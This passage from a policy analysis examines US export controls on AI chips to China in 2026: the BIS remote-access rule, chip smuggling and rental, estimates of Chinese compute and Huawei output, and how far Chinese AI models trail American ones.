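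The reason the Commerce Department gave up the case is disputed. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026) relays the claim in its title from a New York Times report. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed officials told the Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

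In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department issued a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate information. They promised to pursue any crimes Megaspeed may have committed, but no charges were public by December 1.

Whatever the investigation finds, Megaspeed illustrates the problem the Strategy's inventory checks were meant to solve. The company had bought billions of dollars of chips for data centers in friendly countries. By comparing deliveries with installed servers, officials could have found out fairly quickly whether any chips were missing. But American agents inspected the company only after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it.

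### How a Chinese company rents chips it may not buy

Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants to train a model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to it. It rents them from a Malaysian cloud company, which keeps them in a data center in Malaysia. The developer's engineers log in from Beijing, upload their data and software, and start the training run. When it ends, they download the finished weights.

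This was lawful for a long time because US export rules apply to goods, software and technology, and BIS did not count computing power as any of these. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014. Chinese developers could therefore rent the strongest chips, while BIS presumed it would deny any application to ship them to China.

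For about a year, some Chinese companies may also have been able to buy chips for their own data centers abroad. In 2023, BIS had extended its license requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department created a loophole in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Around June 2026, the department said in guidance that it would enforce the license requirement for these companies. It did not tell them to stop using the chips they already had, and the number of those chips is unclear.

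There is no good public figure for how much compute Chinese companies rent, since Grunewald's "almost half" also counts smuggled chips. The US government apparently did not know either. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, drew attention to them.

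Renting keeps chips in better custody than most sales to China would. The chips stay with an owner whose government may let American officials inspect them, as Singapore did with Megaspeed. The owner can also cut off a customer at any time, but this helps only before training finishes, because the customer keeps the trained model. It also depends on the owner being honest and noticing that the customer is dangerous. Terrorists could rent chips too, and the owner's screening would be the main obstacle.

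### Did Chinese developers train models on Blackwell chips?

The public evidence is limited. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to support this. Two months later, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, but the government published no proof.

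The trade statistics are compatible with the claim. Eight H200s at $30,000 each cost $240,000, so a $400,000 server is more likely to contain Blackwell chips, unless a middleman raised the price. This would suggest that Blackwell chips reached China, but it wouldn't connect them to any particular model. A developer that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia before November 2026 would have broken no American rule and would not appear in the trade data.

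### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access on November 16, days after Jensen Huang resigned, and the rule took effect when it was published on November 19. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". But BIS had been working on such a rule for some time. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted that it could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

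The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, has two main parts. One concerns who uses the chips, and the other concerns where they go:

- An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center, anywhere, that will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case.
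- A data center that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips needs a license too.
- Data centers that already served them before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".
- Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt from this part if the exporter files regular reports.

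The first part does not apply to the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which BIS considers less of a threat. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the rule is already in force.

BIS calls the control on data centers "a logical extension" of its earlier ones. If a Chinese company needs a license to receive a chip anywhere in the world, it makes little sense to let the company use the same chip over the internet. BIS fears the compute could support activities including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from these countries to train advanced models on American chips. This is compute denial, because BIS objects to who uses the chips even though they haven't been smuggled.

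The license requirement for the five countries is more about custody, because it concerns chips that might disappear in transit or after arrival. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in its export rules.

### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

Compute counts as significant if the chips' aggregate TPP, the government's measure of arithmetic speed, is above 12,000,000. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H200s, or about 333 B200s at 36,000 each.

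Under the same assumptions as before (10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of listed speed), a cluster of 760 H200s would take more than ten years to train a large model. The threshold is therefore far below what a developer needs to compete at the frontier. The threshold also covers a good deal of inference, because BIS wanted to include running advanced models as well as training them.

A customer might try to stay below the threshold by spreading its work over several data centers. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts "linked" data centers together if they share resources and data as one system. This should catch most attempts to divide a training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It will probably catch less inference, which can run at separate sites without that connection. BIS also dropped its usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American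 content, so exporters can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

The rule has the same weakness as the old restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers, which depended on what the exporter knew about the buyer's plans. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect Chinese ownership. But ten days before the rule took effect, the bureau again postponed a measure that would extend its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. That measure is now on hold until January 10, 2027, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

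The rule also fits oddly with the H200 policy. BIS had licensed Tencent and its subsidiaries to buy 150,000 chips, and the H200s among them could go to data centers in China. A Malaysian data center now needs a license before it can rent Tencent more than about 760 H200s. An official who cared only about custody would have done the reverse, because Malaysia is much easier to inspect. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may move their training to China and use foreign data centers for inference, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. If they do, the rule will reduce their compute and also move some of what remains to places where American officials can't see it.

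The rule seems not to cover chips in the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may legally build data centers on American soil and use them from China. Custody of the chips could hardly be better, but such a data center would help a Chinese developer's training as much as one in Malaysia.

### Objections from industry

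The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about whether earlier deals with Chinese customers were lawful "significant but contestable". This part of the rule is alarming for companies because they had two BIS opinions that cloud access was not an export, and they may now have to defend contracts they signed on that basis. The firm also advises clients to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers.

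The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by law. The policy would then no longer depend on BIS's new reading of its powers. The bill's sponsor, the New York Republican Michael Lawler, argued that existing "physical export controls" don't reach the cloud.

Other objections are commercial. BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual advance comment period, and the effects were quick. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Customers there with existing orders from Dell or Supermicro reportedly learned that their servers would not be coming. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused lending for such projects. According to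 AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule.

Patel and colleagues, who favor some restrictions, had warned a week before the rule that poorly designed ones would damage American interests. Their concern is reasonable, particularly for the five countries. The administration wants foreign customers to build on American technology, but it has now made doing so slower for a Malaysian or Brazilian company than for an American one in the same city. Still, the rule was meant to prevent part of the business that is lost. If a Malaysian operator cancels a project because its main tenant was Chinese, that tenant loses the compute, which a supporter of denial would count as a success.

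### The Chip Security Act

The November rule relies mostly on paperwork and on companies' knowledge of their customers. The Chip Security Act would add a technical check. As introduced in May 2025, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way of verifying their location before export. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user, or had been tampered with. BIS could keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, and the government would study stronger security features for later chips.

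This is closer to the compute security that the Strategy proposed than anything else Washington has considered since 2025. It is due to go into the final defense package, which is not yet law, so the requirements could still change.

The act would help most against the diversion SemiAnalysis describes, in which servers go to Malaysia or Indonesia and then on to China. A location check accurate to within a few hundred kilometers is enough to detect this. The act would do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install new firmware, and nothing about rentals, because rented chips are where they are supposed to be.

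The Chinese government reacted badly in 2025 to the mere possibility that the H20 could report its location. If every exported H200 had to do so, Beijing might refuse the chip altogether. Supporters of denying China chips would not mind, but the United States would lose licensed sales, the only sales to China in which it could know where the chips were.

### The talks with China

The Strategy expressed hope that China would cooperate in keeping chips from rogue actors. The US and Chinese governments began to talk about AI in 2026. After a summit in September, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026), Trump said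 they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

There is no public sign that either meeting dealt with the custody of chips. In public, chips were a source of friction around the November trip. BIS released its rule on the day Trump left for Asia. That same day, Trump commented on Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's complaint that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. He suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If he was right, concern about relations with Beijing delayed action against a suspected smuggler.

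Smuggling is also a poor subject for cooperation between Washington and Beijing. The trade breaks American law, but it gives China compute, so Beijing has no obvious reason to help find the chips. If SemiAnalysis has read the trade statistics correctly, Chinese customs officers are recording the smuggled servers as ordinary imports.

Hendrycks and his coauthors had a narrower kind of cooperation in mind, in which China would guard its own chips against terrorists and other rogue actors, much as Russia guarded its uranium with American help. Both governments would benefit, and China would not have to tell Washington where every chip is. The incident channel could be a modest start if, for instance, it were used when a large number of chips vanished from a Chinese data center. Neither government has publicly proposed this.

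### Custody and denial compared

The table compares the main ways in which a Chinese company can use a restricted American chip.

| Route | Do US officials know where the chip is? | Does China gain compute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed sale to a buyer in China | At delivery, though they may lose track of it later | Yes |
| Rental from a data center in a third country | Usually, if they check the owner's inventory | Yes, until the rental ends |
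| Rental from a data center in the United States | Yes | Yes, until the rental ends |
| Smuggling | No | Yes |

One of the Strategy's metrics is the number of high-end chips whose location is unknown. By late 2026 that number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for China alone, so the United States was doing badly on custody. The licensed H200s contributed little to this problem. Most of the missing chips are presumably in the server rooms of Chinese AI companies, not in the hands of the terrorists the Strategy warns about. But officials can't confirm that, and smugglers who supply a developer in Shenzhen could also supply a more dangerous buyer.

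Supporters of denial object to all four routes because the last column of the table is the same for each, but the routes differ in custody. A licensed sale to a known buyer defeats the purpose of denial, but it can pass the custody test if the chips stay at the licensed location. A smuggled chip fails on both denial and custody, because China gains the compute and no American official knows who has it.

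## Chinese computing power and AI models by December 2026

Whether the licensed sales weakened the United States relative to China depends on how much compute China had without them and how much they added. Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute in 2026 range from about 5 to 14 percent, depending on what they count. Even so, the best Chinese models trailed the best public American ones by only a few months.

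### How much compute China has

Researchers usually measure a country's total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of arithmetic. An H200 counts as one and an H20 as 0.15.

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that all the AI chips Chinese companies could use totaled 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

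| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The numbers for legal purchases and Chinese chips come mostly from sales data and company reports. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk ran simulations that drew each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times for smuggling. The results are fragile enough that news of one alleged $2.6 billion smuggling scheme raised the median for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. A second ChinaTalk article worked backward from the compute that Chinese models need for training and serving users, and also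 got about 2.8 million. Its author worked independently, so the agreement is encouraging, but with ranges this wide it could be coincidence.

The world total was then about 20 million H100-equivalents, which gives China 14 percent. Two other estimates look much lower. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. An October 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, puts about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 in China and 72 percent in the United States.

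These estimates differ mostly in what they count. The 5 percent estimate excludes smuggled chips and chips from all Chinese chipmakers except Huawei, while the 14 percent estimate includes chips that Chinese companies only rent. ChinaTalk's total falls to 9 percent of the world's compute without the rented chips, and to about 6 percent if smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese chipmakers are also excluded. So 14 percent is the better figure for what Chinese developers could use in early 2026, and 10 percent for what they would keep if the US government succeeded in ending the rentals.

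Chinese government figures are roughly compatible with ChinaTalk's count of computing power inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) cites an official total of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that gave about twice as much for the end of 2025. If the speech used the same measure, that is 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million. Data on individual Chinese computing clusters are less complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

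### Huawei's output and its bottlenecks

American sales policy can't directly deprive China of the chips it makes itself, most of which come from Huawei. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, last updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have that of 23 million. Huawei is therefore producing less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of the estimated range. McGuire's December 2025 forecast of between just under 3 and 4 percent, depending on how many chips Huawei could make, has held up well.

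The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right next to the processor and supply it with data. Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory Huawei could get:

- About 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. They are meant for processing prompts, which is mostly arithmetic.
- About 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before US controls on HBM took effect, or smuggled in during 2025.
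- About 240,000 use Chinese HBM.
- About 80,000 use HBM smuggled in during 2026.

In September 2025, Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* cited a SemiAnalysis forecast that China's main memory maker would produce enough HBM in 2026 for at most 300,000 of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM agrees, but Huawei found other memory for more than a million chips. It probably can't repeat this on that scale, because the stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM.

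The other bottleneck is chipmaking tools. US and allied controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last through 2030. The best Huawei chip of 2026 does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. As Chinese memory production grows, slow chips should become a bigger constraint by 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is no more than 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

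Huawei does better on inference than these numbers suggest. Its newest HBM chip probably costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300 and has half the memory bandwidth, so the two are about equal in bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei's software is less mature, so customers probably get a smaller share of the listed performance from its chips than from Nvidia's.

All this is good evidence that the controls on memory and tools have limited Chinese production. But Trump relaxed the controls on finished chips, which work differently. Like Feith, the Institute for Progress argues that selling American chips would do little to hold Huawei back, and Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 fits that view. Some supporters of denial in Congress are also seeking tighter controls on tools. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) describes a bill to further limit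 China's access to the machines and parts it needs for advanced chips.

### What the scenario studies assumed

The studies that estimated the effect of H200 sales assumed far larger sales than Nvidia made. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sold 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, about 9 percent and 3 percent of the compute he expected it to produce in those years. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could permit up to one million H200s, slightly more than Khawam's estimate of nearly 900,000.

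The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that a million H200s would raise China's new compute in 2026 by 250 percent, which implies Chinese production worth about 400,000 H200s. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei alone would produce more than twice that much. On the later estimate, a million H200s would have roughly doubled China's new compute instead of more than tripling it. McGuire's claim holds up better against Epoch AI's estimates, since three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output and about three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2028.

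A rough calculation gives the effect on the American lead. Suppose the world started 2026 with 20 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia added 23 million during the year. If 72 percent of the total is in the United States and 10 percent in China, the United States has 7.2 times as much compute as China. If the H200s for China come on top of this and don't reduce the American supply, the lead changes as follows:

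| H200s sold to China | US compute as a multiple of China's |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.2 |
| 80,000 (probable deliveries) | 7.1 |
| 880,000 (approvals by May 2026) | 6.0 |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 4.2 |

The calculation leaves out the chips that Google, AMD and others made in 2026, so it somewhat overstates the effect of the sales. The same method suggests that the H20 mattered less for the lead. The April 2025 ban withheld H20s that could together do about as much arithmetic as 130,000 H200s. Adding them to China's share of the 20 million would have lowered the lead from 7.2 to 6.8, though the effect on inference would have been larger.

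### Approved and delivered chips beside the largest US data center

The largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's total. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.16 million. In "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", from September, Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment, excluding cooling.

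The calculation also assumes that all 879,868 chips approved by May 2026 were H200s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each, and that each chip needs 1,300 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network. Finally, it assumes that about 80,000 chips were delivered by late October, the estimate based on Nvidia's revenue at $30,000 per chip.

| | Approved | Probably delivered | Colossus 2 |
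| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 80,000 | 1.16 million |
| Total TPP | 13.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 18.3 billion |
| Processing power relative to Colossus 2 | 76% | 7% | 100% |
| IT power | 1,144 MW | 104 MW | 946 MW |
| IT power relative to Colossus 2 | 121% | 11% | 100% |

The approved chips would have needed about a fifth more electricity than Colossus 2 to provide three quarters of its processing power. This is plausible because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

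Total processing power depends on the mix of chips. AMD's MI325X is faster than the H200, and if every approved chip had been just under the 21,000 TPP ceiling that the Bureau of Industry and Security set, the total would have matched Colossus 2. If many were weaker chips, the total would have been lower. The electricity figure is less certain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that chips worth 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each. At that rate the approved chips would need only 590 megawatts, but the average includes many newer, more efficient chips, so it is probably too low for H200s. The chips delivered, likely 50,000 to 100,000, would have 4 to 9 percent of Colossus 2's processing power.

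The approved chips would also have been spread over many companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Tencent's 150,000 would have been the largest known block. They would have had 13 percent of the processing power of Colossus 2 and almost twice the processing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, described H200 shipments to China as "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, Inquisitr reports. That is fair for Nvidia, because even the approved chips amount to only about two weeks of its 2026 output, measured in compute. But if all of them had arrived, they would have equaled everything Huawei was expected to make that year. The chips that did arrive equaled about a month of Huawei's production.

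Judged by the sales US officials approved, the H200 policy therefore fails the relative-power test by a clear margin, but China has received so few of the chips that the policy has hardly affected relative power. Beijing and later Nvidia, rather than US officials, caused this gap between approvals and deliveries. The larger effect is still possible, because the roughly 600,000 H200s that EconoTimes reports are in Hong Kong together have about half the processing power of Colossus 2.

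### How far behind Chinese models are

Most comparisons are between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between them is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the countries, though it ignores any closed Chinese models that are better than the open ones.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On its own index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, with a score difference similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.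 Epoch AI found a wider gap in cybersecurity in its October report, "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber".

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private. Developers can't train on private questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more accurate.

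The trend is also hard to interpret. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024, and gaps in 2026 at roughly 2 to 3.5 months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both can be right, because V3 was an ordinary chatbot model, and a month later R1 caught up with a new type of American model that reasons at length before it answers. Since the measured gap can change this much within weeks, it is weak evidence of the effect of any one export decision.

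These comparisons include only models that the public can use. American companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they have less compute to build them with. If American companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, the real gap could be considerably larger than three months.

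The gaps also don't measure how many users a country can serve. If two countries have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that country is more powerful. The difference matters more as AI does more work on its own, since a company or an army could put thousands of copies on a problem at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Much of that growth in capacity came from newer chips, which Chinese companies can't legally buy. So China's share of this capacity is probably smaller than its share of compute, though rented and smuggled Blackwell chips narrow the difference.

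China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But many users run Chinese models on their own hardware without paying the developer, so revenue understates how widely people use these models.

But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Anyone can download and use such a model, including the rogue actors who were the Strategy's main concern.

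### Why the gap is so narrow

If only compute mattered, China would be much further behind. McGuire found that leading training runs grow 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 16 months to match the size of the leader's current training run. The measured gaps are much shorter. National totals are only a rough guide to one developer's compute because, as Epoch AI points out, much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs. A Chinese company could narrow its disadvantage by using a larger share of its chips for a single model.

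Licensed H200s did almost nothing to narrow the gap between Chinese and US models. The first sizable deliveries came in the summer of 2026, when the gap had already averaged about four months since January, and a new model takes months to develop. Older legal sales of chips such as the H800 matter more. Transformer reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s for $294,000, not counting the cost of the model it started from.

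Smuggled and rented chips are a stronger explanation, since they account for just over half of ChinaTalk's total and include most of the newest hardware. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the signal delay between China and the data center. That seems wrong, because chips in training mainly exchange data with each other inside the data center, so a fraction of a second's delay in an engineer's commands matters little. A reader who made this objection in a comment on the article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

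Chinese chips contribute more to inference than to training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says these chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training. There is some evidence of such training, including Zhipu's GLM-5. The delivery company Meituan also claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Many Chinese chips also contain foreign parts. Huawei's best chip of 2025 had processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies.

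Efficient methods surely help Chinese developers, whose shortage of chips gives them more reason to save compute. Hugging Face links this shortage to the recent wave of efficient open models. But the methods give China only a limited advantage, because its developers publish many of them and American companies can use them on far more chips. They better explain how China keeps up with less compute than why the gap would shrink.

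The last explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), the two Republican chairmen list distillation, smuggling and remote access as the ways China is trying to "cheat and steal" its way to winning. DeepSeek has said that it did not train R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Distillation would explain why Chinese developers stay close behind but rarely lead, and perhaps why their models do worse on private benchmarks, since copying may transfer familiar skills better than unfamiliar ones. However, overfitting to public tests would produce the same pattern.

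Chinese developers most likely stay close behind the leading American models because efficient methods and distillation reduce the compute they need, and smuggled, rented and older legal chips supply enough of it. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much each factor contributes. If distillation contributes a lot, chip controls alone can't produce a long lead in released models, because every American release helps the followers catch up. The controls could still limit how many copies of a model China can run.

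### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have continued to complain of a shortage of computing power. McGuire notes that DeepSeek did so again in December 2025, in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. In January 2026, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described an industry less optimistic about its prospects than headlines suggested, and gave the compute gap as a main reason.

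By September 2025, Chinese authorities had reportedly concluded that domestic processors matched or exceeded the Nvidia products that US rules allowed. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, took this to mean that "China is not desperate for our chips." The publication Transformer called such official announcements propaganda, and SemiAnalysis speculated that they were a tactic to get the US to approve sales of a stronger chip.

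Chinese developers can blame a chip shortage to excuse trailing their rivals and to argue for more chips from their government, while the government can deny the shortage to strengthen its position in trade talks. The companies' purchases are more informative than either side's statements. They have kept ordering Nvidia chips, paying well above the normal price when they had to. This shows that American chips are valuable to them, but not how much worse their models are without those chips.

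### What the evidence can show about denial

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed with free access to American chips after 2022, so it is unclear from a three-month gap how much the controls achieved. They may have achieved very little, or they may have prevented China from taking the lead.

The evidence that export controls have held China back is strongest for chipmaking. Huawei can't get enough HBM or the best lithography machines, and its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. China might have lagged in chipmaking anyway, but Huawei probably wouldn't stockpile foreign memory and use slower substitutes if it could freely buy what it needed. The evidence is weaker for China's total compute, because smuggling and rentals have replaced part of what the controls withheld. It is weakest for models. Crawford and Mast said after a classified briefing that the controls had strengthened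 the American advantage, but they published no evidence that outsiders could check.

On one measure, the gap between US and Chinese AI shrank between late 2024 and mid-2026, a period that includes the H20 ban. This is some evidence that Chinese progress didn't depend on a steady supply of H20s, but it isn't conclusive. Chinese companies still had the 1.5 million H20s they had already bought, and the ban gave them a stronger reason to smuggle chips.

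The remote-access rule of November 2026 may provide a better test. If officials enforce it, Chinese developers could lose much of their access to rented chips, which ChinaTalk estimates are their largest source of compute. If the gap between American and Chinese models then widened by late 2027, especially on private benchmarks, that would suggest rented chips had been keeping it small. If it stayed at three or four months, efficient methods and distillation would look more important. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Beijing could admit more H200s, Huawei could run out of foreign memory, or American companies could change how long they hold back their best models.
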